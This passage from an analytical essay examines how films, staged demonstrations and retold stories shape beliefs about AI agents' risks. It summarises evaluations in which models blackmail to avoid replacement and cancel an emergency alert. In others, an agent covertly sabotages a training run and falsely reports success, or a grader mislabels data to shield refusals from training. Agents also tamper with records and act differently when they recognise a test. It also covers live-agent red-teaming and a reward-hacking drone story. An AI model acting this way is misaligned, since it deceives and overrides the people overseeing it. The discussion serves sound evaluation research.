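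The quotations in Congress are weak evidence of influence, since a politician who has already chosen a policy may cite a bestseller because voters know it. Reagan's conversation with Thatcher is better evidence because he had no audience to please, but it doesn't show whether he would have taken a different position at Reykjavik without the novel.

Valerie Hudson, a foreign policy specialist, argues in Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues (2019), *Popular Culture Matters*, that officials have many stories in mind, often contradictory ones. In her view, neither public admissions of influence nor factual errors traceable to a novel are enough to establish what effect a particular story had. She adds that a story can help persuade colleagues only if they know it too. In 2003, so few officers had seen *The Battle of Algiers*, a film about an urban insurgency, that the Pentagon had to arrange a special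 screening.

Daniel and Musgrave reply that they deliberately chose a hard case. Sceptics would expect fiction to matter least among senior officials deciding on war and national survival, so signs of influence there should make influence elsewhere more credible. This is a reasonable argument that the effect exists, but it does not indicate how large the effect is.

According to Daniel and Musgrave, the television series *24*, in which torture regularly produces the information the hero needs, affected US military interrogators so strongly that officials asked the producers to show torture failing, but the producers did not do so. The interrogators' superiors evidently feared that neither professional training nor written rules were enough to displace the belief, learned from the series, that torture works.

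### The survey on "killer robots"

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction influences opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Opponents campaign against them as "killer robots", and supporters accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films.

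Young and Carpenter, writing for Good Authority, describe their survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

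Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections, and Young and Carpenter conclude that American opposition comes more from legitimate fears about the weapons than from scaremongering.

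The survey is good evidence that a frightening name does not create the opposition. It is weaker evidence about the slow effect of decades of films, because it had no comparison group of people who had never encountered them. Most American adults have probably encountered the Terminator already, so one more reminder may add nothing. The open answers don't settle the matter either, because people may not recognize which of their beliefs came from fiction. The readers Marsh and colleagues studied came to think they had already known what a story had just taught them. With 500 people in each half of the sample, the survey could also have missed a real difference of four or five percentage points.

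The result for devoted viewers is also hard to interpret, because they chose to watch science fiction themselves, and people who already worry about machines may choose to watch more films about them. Such viewers are not hostile to technology in general. Among 1,015 US adults surveyed in February 2024, those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, and other surveys have linked watching science fiction to support for AI.

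Officers and engineers grew up with the same films as everybody else, so a label that has no effect on the public may well have none on them. A sample of the public cannot confirm this because it would include too few service members. About 1.3 million of some 260 million American adults are on active military duty, or roughly five in a sample of 1,000. The people who work with these systems also have technical knowledge, orders and careers that could strengthen or weaken a film's influence.

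The survey also measured attitudes toward autonomous weapons, not beliefs about how they might fail. An officer who fears that such a weapon could mistake a tractor for a tank and one who fears that it could turn on its own side would both count as opponents, but only the second fear resembles a film plot.

### How campaigners and officials use the films

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter also interviewed leaders of the campaign to ban these weapons and observed its main events. She argues elsewhere that campaign groups were channelling a concern the public already had, although the phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect press coverage.

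*Friday Nerd Blegging*, by Carpenter, reports that most of the references to science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers, although campaigners sometimes made their own. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published a piece in 2014 titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Carpenter also noticed that people on opposing sides used science fiction jokes to ease tension and feel part of the same group. A reference to the Terminator in a meeting may therefore be weak evidence of what the speaker expects a machine to do.

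Some specialists think the films matter more than that. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, writes that he is "continually struck" by their influence on the debate (quoted by the Estonian defence research centre ICDS, 2018). He wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The moral and tactical objections of Young and Carpenter's respondents suggest that many would. However, Scharre was describing what he heard in professional discussions, which their survey did not cover.

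Officials also mention the films to dismiss a concern. TechSpot's *The Terminator at 40* quotes Paul Scully, then Britain's technology minister, who warned in 2023 that people who talked only about a "rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the benefits of AI. He was objecting to a narrow focus on human extinction. But the phrase could also lead listeners to dismiss every warning about AI as science fiction, including one about an agent with too much access to the finance system.

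The films also offer a hopeful picture. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed machine protects a boy from another machine and obeys his orders. US written submissions to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2022 similarly described the technology as able to protect people from harm, carry out the commands of human decision makers and use force more accurately than people can. Military planners have long justified new weapons by their accuracy, so the likeness does not show that any diplomat had the film in mind. Still, anyone studying the influence of these films should look for excessive trust as well as excessive fear.

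### *WarGames* and a president's question

In one well-documented case, a film led a government to discover a real weakness. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses a home computer and a telephone line to search for unreleased video games. He unknowingly connects to a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. Military officers mistake the computer's simulation for a real Soviet attack, and the computer keeps trying to launch real missiles.

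According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

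In September 1984, after further work by officials, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which set a national policy for protecting government computer and communications systems. The directive described these systems as highly vulnerable to interception and unauthorised access, and gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting them. Members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency having such power over civilian systems, and a 1987 law gave responsibility for most of those systems to a civilian agency.

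The film was right about outside access partly because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967. Kaplan reports that Ware told them an outsider could plausibly reach a military computer, because officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left a connection open. Specialists inside the government already knew about the problem, but Ware's warning was 16 years old by the time the film brought the issue to the attention of the president, who could order an inquiry.

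*WarGames* led Reagan to ask a question, which he had Vessey investigate, but he recommended *Red Storm Rising* to Thatcher as an account of what the Soviet Union actually intended. An inquiry can correct what a story gets wrong. Vessey's finding that outsiders could get into military networks did not depend on the existence of a computer that could start a nuclear war, like the one in the film.

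NSDD-145 addressed only one of the two failures in the plot. The other, a machine that does not distinguish a game from reality, must have seemed more fanciful in 1983. Claude Mythos 5 made a comparable mistake when it took the real internet for part of a staged test.

President Biden's viewing of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), whose villain is an AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel, is a weaker example. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden watched the film at Camp David before signing his executive order on AI in October 2023, and that the film gave him more to worry about if he was not worried already. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning. Officials had been working on the order for months, and nobody has identified a provision that came from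 the film.

### Fiction that armed forces commission

Some armed forces now pay for stories to influence what their own people expect. The best-known advocates are P. W. Singer, a political scientist, and August Cole, a former defence journalist, who wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a future war between the United States and China. In their method, which they call "useful fiction", the writer starts from research on real technologies and trends, builds a plot around them, and cites the sources in notes. In 2023, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published *Stories from Tomorrow*, a collection of useful fiction by Singer and Cole. France's defence ministry recruited science fiction writers in 2019 to imagine future threats.

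Part of the case for the method is that officers who would never finish a long technical report may read a novel. Soldiers have long done so. NATO forces in the Cold War read Clancy and Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War*, which described the war they were preparing to fight. A story can also show how several small failures combine in one place on one day, which a list of risks does not. A writer could follow an unpatched laptop from an AI agent's false report to a breach months later, giving readers a vivid example of a failure that films leave out. If people overrate dramatic failures because examples come to mind easily, a good story of this kind might partly correct the bias.

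Writers of this kind of fiction usually present it as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Air University's *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, a review of three novels about a war between the United States and China, quotes the writer Andrew Liptak, who thinks such fiction is valuable because it helps strategists work out what to ask next. The review objects that authors who get the future badly wrong can excuse themselves by saying it was just fiction, and argues that the quality of their ideas matters if they want to influence military leaders and policy. Hudson raises the related worry that an author can build a story to promote a favoured policy, citing *Ghost Fleet* as an example, and asks how an official is supposed to resist being swayed by the story.

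The psychological experiments support both the advocates and the critics. Readers in the study by Marsh and colleagues learned both correct facts and errors from stories, so an accurate story should teach something. But readers seldom check a story's claims as they read, and they may forget that a claim came from a story. Notes at the back of a novel help only those who read them. A commissioned story may also get less scrutiny than a commercial film, because the officers' own institution has approved it.

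Supporters of useful fiction mostly point to its readership and to the senior people who recommend it. This shows that the stories reach their audience, but not that readers judge risks better afterwards. A fair test would give one group of officers a story about an agent failure and another group a plain briefing with the same facts. Several weeks later, both groups would explain what could go wrong with a new system and estimate how likely each failure was. Without such a comparison, the claim that useful fiction improves judgement rests on general research into stories and on the experience of the people who write and commission them.

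### When the machine has read the stories

Fiction may affect AI models as well as people's beliefs about them, because language models learn from text that includes novels, film summaries and decades of argument about whether AI will turn on its makers. In tests, Anthropic's models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced, and the company has traced this behavior partly to training text that portrays AI as evil.

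A language model first learns to predict how text continues, and later training turns it into an assistant. In many stories, a computer that learns it will be switched off fights back. If a test puts the model in a similar scene and its later training does not cover the situation well, the model may fight back too, because the stories have made that continuation likely. This can happen even if the model has no lasting wish to survive, and a threat produced this way would be just as real to the person who received it.

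It is hard to tell how much of the blackmail came from fiction, because the same training text also contains accounts of human blackmailers, news reports, and papers by safety researchers that describe this behaviour. Anthropic knows its training data better than outsiders do, but a company may also find it more comfortable to blame old stories than its own methods. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the stories about evil AI and one without, and put both through the same scenarios.

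If Anthropic is right, some models may resist when threatened because they imitate stories they have read. A practitioner who learned from films that a threatened AI will resist could then be correct about those models, but the belief would be a poor guide to when they will resist. Films suggest that resistance comes with greater intelligence, whereas imitation would make it depend on what the model read, how its developers trained it afterwards and how closely a situation resembles a familiar plot. A test that closely follows such a plot would also be weak evidence about how the same model behaves while it installs patches, a task that few stories describe.

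## Beliefs learned from demonstrations

A demonstration is better evidence than a film because the audience sees something that really happened. A vendor may show a patching agent updating fifty laptops without help, and a security researcher may show the same agent obeying an instruction hidden in a support ticket. The vendor's audience will probably trust the agent more afterward, and the researcher's audience will probably be alarmed. Both groups have good evidence that the agent can do what they saw, but they haven't learned how often it does so, because somebody chose the task, the conditions and the run to show.

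### An hour in an AI-flown F-16

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the US Air Force, rode in the front seat of an X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified so that AI software can fly it. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, describes a mock dogfight over California at more than 550 miles an hour, in which the jet came within 1,000 feet of a human-piloted F-16. Kendall climbed out after about an hour and said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

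The flight tested manoeuvring. According to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*, the two aircraft at one point chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to fire a missile. The human pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and the contest was roughly even. Kendall thought a less experienced pilot would have lost.

A decision to launch also depends on whether the aircraft ahead is hostile, whether the rules allow an attack and who else is nearby. In the mock dogfight, everybody knew in advance which aircraft was the opponent. Neither Copp nor Defense One mentions a test of target identification or weapon release. Kendall would have had the same hour-long flight with software that flew superbly but could not tell an airliner from a bomber.

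His trust had limits that are easy to leave out when retelling the story. He told Copp that humans would always oversee the use of weapons, and days later he told a conference that the United States still had to work out how to apply the laws of war to automated machines. He had also gone to the base partly to show public confidence in the technology, so he may have been displaying a belief he already held.

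Copp reports about two dozen similar flights between September 2023 and Kendall's flight. Neither report establishes that the software made no serious error in any of them. Even if it made none, a true error rate of 12 per cent per flight would still produce 24 clean flights in a row about one time in twenty. Engineers know the shortcut that after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. The shortcut assumes that every trial tests the same software, but the developers kept changing it between flights, so these flights are even weaker evidence of reliability.

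### From one run to a rate

Demonstrations of failure have a similar problem. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, a single run lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent runs all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With *p* at 1 per cent and *k* at 300, this is about 95 per cent.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Seen at least once in 20 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
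|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 run in 100 | 18% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2% | 26% | 95% |

A researcher who makes 300 runs and shows the worst one will almost always have a failure to show, whether the agent fails in 1 per cent of runs or in 50. An audience that sees only that run cannot tell which rate is correct. Vendors can select successes in the same way. If an agent completes a task one time in five and the vendor records ten attempts, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one recording shows a success.

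The formula assumes that every run uses the same scenario. In practice, researchers often revise the scenario between runs and keep the changes that bring out the behaviour, so the final version may produce it nearly every time. That rate is real for the final scenario, but researchers selected that scenario because it produced the behaviour, and counting the final runs does not correct for the selection.

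To get from a demonstration to a rate for their own work, an audience would need to know:

- how many runs used the same set-up, and how many of them showed the behaviour
- how many other set-ups the demonstrators tried and dropped
- who or what decided that a run counted
- which tools, permissions and alternatives the agent had
- how often a comparable situation comes up in the audience's own organisation.

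People seldom ask how often the demonstrated situation arises in ordinary work, though this can matter more than the other details of the demonstration. The chance of the behaviour on an ordinary task is roughly the chance of meeting the situation multiplied by the chance of the behaviour in that situation. If an agent misbehaves in 90 per cent of runs of a scenario, but a company's agents meet that scenario once in 100,000 tasks, the company should expect about nine such failures per million tasks.

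Even a failure rate with a stated denominator can mislead if the test conditions differ from ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 hacking tests, but all of those tests ran with an open internet connection and without the usual cyber safeguards.

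### The blackmail experiments

The best-known demonstration of failure by AI agents is a set of experiments on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. The term means that an agent works against the people it is supposed to serve. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the set-up for readers interested in law and national security. A model worked as an email agent for a fictional company, and in some versions was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. It could learn from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it at five o'clock and was having an affair. Some versions included emails in which colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so persuasion looked hopeless.

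Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of them, which were 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options.

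Salib reports that no model blackmailed anyone in the experiments' control condition, where nothing threatened the model. This is good evidence that the threat of replacement, rather than a general tendency to blackmail, produced the behaviour in that scenario, but it is not evidence about how common the scenario is.

Results varied more in other scenarios. When a competitor asked for confidential plans that would serve the model's assigned goal, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them in 4 per cent of runs, while some models did so in 99 or 100 per cent. In a version that Anthropic called "extremely contrived", Kyle was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the models cancelled the emergency alert about 60 per cent of the time on average. People who remember only that "AI will kill to survive" forget how contrived the scenario was and how much the models differed.

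Salib, a legal scholar, wrote that the results do not imply that 96 per cent of real email agents would blackmail their managers. But he also wrote that such situations arise frequently, because companies regularly replace one model with another. Replacement is routine, but the experiments measured what models did in a much rarer situation, where they also had the decision-maker's guilty secret in the mailbox, a deadline the same afternoon and proof that nobody would listen to an appeal.

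### Progress on the original tests

The 2025 rates are out of date for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. An officer or security manager who still quotes the 96 per cent figure as a fact about Claude is describing a model that Anthropic has replaced several times.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model was trained on scenarios like the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer version of the same work, that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios. In their experiments, this kind of training reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such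 training.

A less direct method worked better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The model never had to act on a dilemma of its own during this training, but its failures on the test fell to about zero and its audit results improved. An improvement that carries over to such different circumstances is better evidence that the model's behaviour has really changed, although Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

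Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's safety documentation for Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results because the model had often said it was being evaluated. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent, so recognising the test accounted for some of its good behaviour.

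*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a method of prompting models to reason about ethics, reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios, and the models mostly refused. It concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. A demonstration that becomes famous can stop being a useful test, because developers train against it and models learn about it from text.

### New failures in summer 2026

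Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in newer models, again in simulations, and published four. In the one closest to scheming, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The project leader had overruled its objection to an experiment that would alter a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini then put a file of zeros where the training program would look for its real data. The program ran for three hours and changed nothing of substance, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions before the release.

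Gemini covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, and in 8 more it interfered but told the team. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 runs, though most sometimes blocked or altered the work openly.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. By Lynch and colleagues' method for calculating error bars, 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent, and none in 20 with a rate as high as 16 per cent. They warn against ranking models on such figures, because they developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and might have found other models' weak points with the same effort. Gemini's output also included a remark that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

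In the fraud case, the agent is too obedient. GPT-5.5 ran on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. It sent eleven investors a notice with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later deleted the spreadsheet line recording a $35,000 payment to Marcus. In other runs, it refused to send the notice or warned the investors without telling Marcus. The number of runs in which the agent tampered with records ranged from 0 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to all 20 (DeepSeek V4). Depending on which run they saw, viewers would have learned that agents help fraudsters or that agents inform on their users.

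The best-controlled of the four cases concerns models that grade other models. Claude models read transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label each one as compliant or non-compliant with the instruction. When told that "non-compliant" examples would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When told that "compliant" examples would be used that way instead, it gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time. The transcripts were identical, so the difference must come from the stated consequence. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut the error rate from 85.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

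In the last case, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a nervous employee of a fictional Anthropic team to raise a confidential safety problem with outside researchers. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably score such coaching automatically, so they instead counted how often a model itself sent confidential material outside the company. Opus 4.5 did so in none of 20 runs of a revised scenario. They therefore have no rate for the coaching, although it is the most detailed of the four cases.

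### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, tested agents on real software instead of in a fictional company. The six agents had their own email accounts, a shared chat server, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them and found at least ten significant security breaches.

Some of the methods needed no technical skill. One researcher asked an agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret from its owner and to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated requests, it wiped its entire local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when the same person asked for the whole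 email, Jarvis sent it with the number included.

Even without a failure rate, an administrator can learn from the Jarvis case that an agent that refuses one wording of a request may still comply with another. *Agents of Chaos* does not estimate how often its failures occur, on the grounds that a single counterexample is enough to establish a vulnerability. It also describes several attacks that did not work, including a request for help in faking the sender of an email. This is useful because vendors and attackers tend to leave out their unsuccessful attempts, but the paper does not list every attempt, so nobody can compute a failure rate from it.

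The conditions resembled an office more closely than the blackmail experiments did, since real people sent messages to agents that could act on them. They were also unusually permissive. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, some had full administrator rights, and people other than their owners could freely give them instructions. A company that limits who can write to its agent and what the agent may run has removed some of the routes the researchers used to get in.

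### The dispute over staged tests

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming repeats the mistakes of scientists in the 1970s who believed they had taught apes to use language. They lived with their animals, hoped for a breakthrough and wrote down the most impressive signs the animals made. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had shared their hopes, recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and counted what Nim did. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

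In the paper, written at the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdote in claims about AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and, because the model could not browse, operated the website for it. They also object that menacing cover stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, but when one of the instructions is to shut down, the wavering is called "resisting shutdown".

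These criticisms only partly fit the blackmail experiments. Anthropic ran controls and reported rates for many models, so its evidence was more than an anecdote. But the scenario did close off harmless options and push the model toward the harmful one, as critics complained, and Anthropic had said much the same. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often each striking example occurred and clearly describe the circumstances. The 2026 follow-up largely does this.

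David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, made the objection more bluntly in a television interview, which Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports on. According to the news aggregator AllMind's entry of the same title, Sacks said that the researchers had needed more than 200 versions of the prompt and that nobody had observed such behaviour in real use. If the number is right, it is a strong reason not to read 96 per cent as a forecast, though it doesn't cast doubt on Anthropic's report of what the models did when given the final prompt.

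People who run such tests reply that they want to find failures before agents can do damage. Lynch and colleagues call their cases early warning signs and say they are not real incidents. Car makers run crash tests for a similar purpose. The tests show which part of a car gives way and aren't meant to estimate how often drivers hit walls.

A good example supports the reply. When Anthropic investigated the blackmail, it found that nearly all its safety training at the time had consisted of chat, with no tools for the model to use, and that this had not prepared the model to act as an agent. That gap would have needed fixing even if no deployed agent ever came across a secret it could use for blackmail. A case from outside the laboratory also provides some support. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer in a blog post, which they interpret as an attempt to make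 him change his mind. The agent had no secret to threaten him with, so the case only partly resembles blackmail.

Staged tests are therefore a sound way to find out how agents can fail, but a poor way to estimate how often they do. Summerfield and colleagues fear the harm that results when an audience takes evidence that a failure can happen as evidence of how often it happens. Researchers can measure whether audiences make this mistake.

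### Measured changes in belief

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans without a computing background read three texts on the dangers of AI, including an account of the blackmail experiments. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. They did not hold users or developers more or less responsible for harm caused by AI, and the evidence on whether they now feared losing control of AI was inconclusive.

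Readers lost confidence in testing even though the blackmail account describes a test that found a problem. They may have taken the failure as a fact about AI and overlooked that safety testing had uncovered it. The result is tentative, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change, and because nobody can separate the effect of the blackmail account from that of the other two texts. Among another 718 people, who read neutral descriptions of AI, presenting the systems as humanlike made little difference, so what a text reports seems to matter more than how human it makes AI sound.

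A live event can also change estimates of risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and audience questions followed. The event was an argument about extinction, not a demonstration of an agent, but it is a rare case in which researchers recorded the same people's beliefs just before and just after.

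Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70, but those are adjacent steps on a seven-step scale. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. Some may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no follow-up survey a month later. The speaker and one other person analysed the results.

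Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. These newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after an hour of hearing mainly one speaker. Many officers and officials are new to AI when they attend their first briefing or demonstration, and they may respond in the same way. The Harvard survey cannot confirm this because it did not record whether any participants held such jobs.

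## Beliefs learned from retold incidents

Most people who can describe an AI agent's failure heard about it from a colleague, a conference speaker or a news article, and that source was often repeating someone else's account. Three often-retold stories vary in accuracy. The US Air Force never ran the simulation in which a drone supposedly killed its operator. The story of an army neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks is probably a legend. A coding agent did delete a company's live database.

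### A drone that killed its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on the future of air combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of nearly 70 speakers. He was involved in test flights of F-16s that can dogfight without a pilot.

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the society's own summary, reports that Hamilton described "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. After it was trained not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower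 that carried the operator's orders. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", which sounds as if the test had actually been run.

Robinson and Bridgewater put Hamilton's story under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the computer network in the *Terminator* films. The next talk they summarized was by an officer who uses fiction to make decision makers think about future technology. Readers could not have known that Hamilton's story was closer to that kind of fiction than to a test report.

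By 1 June the story was all over the internet, and its details changed as it spread. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* mentioned the simulation in the text but not in the headline. The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone 'Killed' Human Operator During Simulation Test* presented one colonel's talk as an Air Force warning to military units. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* described the single test as "several simulations". Breezy Scroll added a directive, "Kill anyone who gets in your way", which does not appear in the conference summary.

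Psychologists have long studied this kind of drift. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett had one person read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" and write it down from memory, then had the next person do the same with that version, and so on down a chain. The story became shorter, and strange details disappeared or turned into familiar ones. By the end of one chain, an eerie ghost story had become an ordinary one about a fight and a death. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had people pass on a description of a picture by word of mouth. After five or six retellings, about 70 per cent of the details were gone, and those that remained had become more prominent.

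People also change a message to fit what they already believe. Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) had chains of ten people pass on information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people altered them to match their own view of the risk. The altered messages then influenced the next person.

Journalists had the summary in front of them, so forgetting cannot explain much of how the drone story changed. Several sites copied Hamilton's quotation almost word for word. Most of the changes came in headlines and opening sentences, where writers have to shorten the story and want to attract readers. As in the laboratory chains, every retelling kept the killing, but some left out the word "simulated".

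On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton told the society he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023).

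Stefanek and Hamilton both said that the Air Force had never run the experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* raised a reasonable doubt about Stefanek's denial, since a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, but Hamilton commanded the operations group at Eglin.

### Why specialists found it plausible

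The story describes reward hacking. Suppose a drone in training earns one point for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, but the operator forbids it to strike three of them. The designers then add a five-point penalty for killing the operator.

| What the drone does | Score at first | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator and strikes all ten sites | 10 | 5 |
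| Destroys the tower and strikes all ten sites | 10 | 10 |

If each strike earns one point, the operator forbids *k* strikes, and killing the operator loses *c* points, the drone scores higher by killing the operator whenever *c* is less than *k*. A large enough penalty removes that incentive, but the drone can still gain points by destroying the communications tower. Training by trial and error strengthens whatever raised the score, so the drone could learn either behavior without resenting anyone. A better rule would give points only for strikes the operator has approved, because a drone with no operator could then score nothing. The drone might still raise its score by misleading the operator into approving more strikes.

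Specialists had seen AI agents exploit loopholes in their objectives before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and might close its eyes. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists many real cases, including a boat-racing agent that circled hitting targets and never finished the race, and a Tetris program that learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, mentions a catalogue with dozens more. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in almost any reward they design.

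None of this is evidence that the simulation took place, and some details should have raised doubts. A drone can learn that killing its operator raises its score only by doing it in training. The simulation would therefore have needed an operator who could die and a drone that could fire without the approval the task required. The War Zone asked how the drone could have got round that approval, and why the designers had only deducted points for attacks on its own side when they could have made them impossible. Full Fact notes that defence and AI experts were very sceptical of the first reports.

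The mechanism is real, but nobody has shown that a military drone did this in a test. The story also fits current AI agents only loosely, because most follow written instructions and do not collect points as they work. The nearest office equivalent is an instruction with a measurable target, such as maximum uptime.

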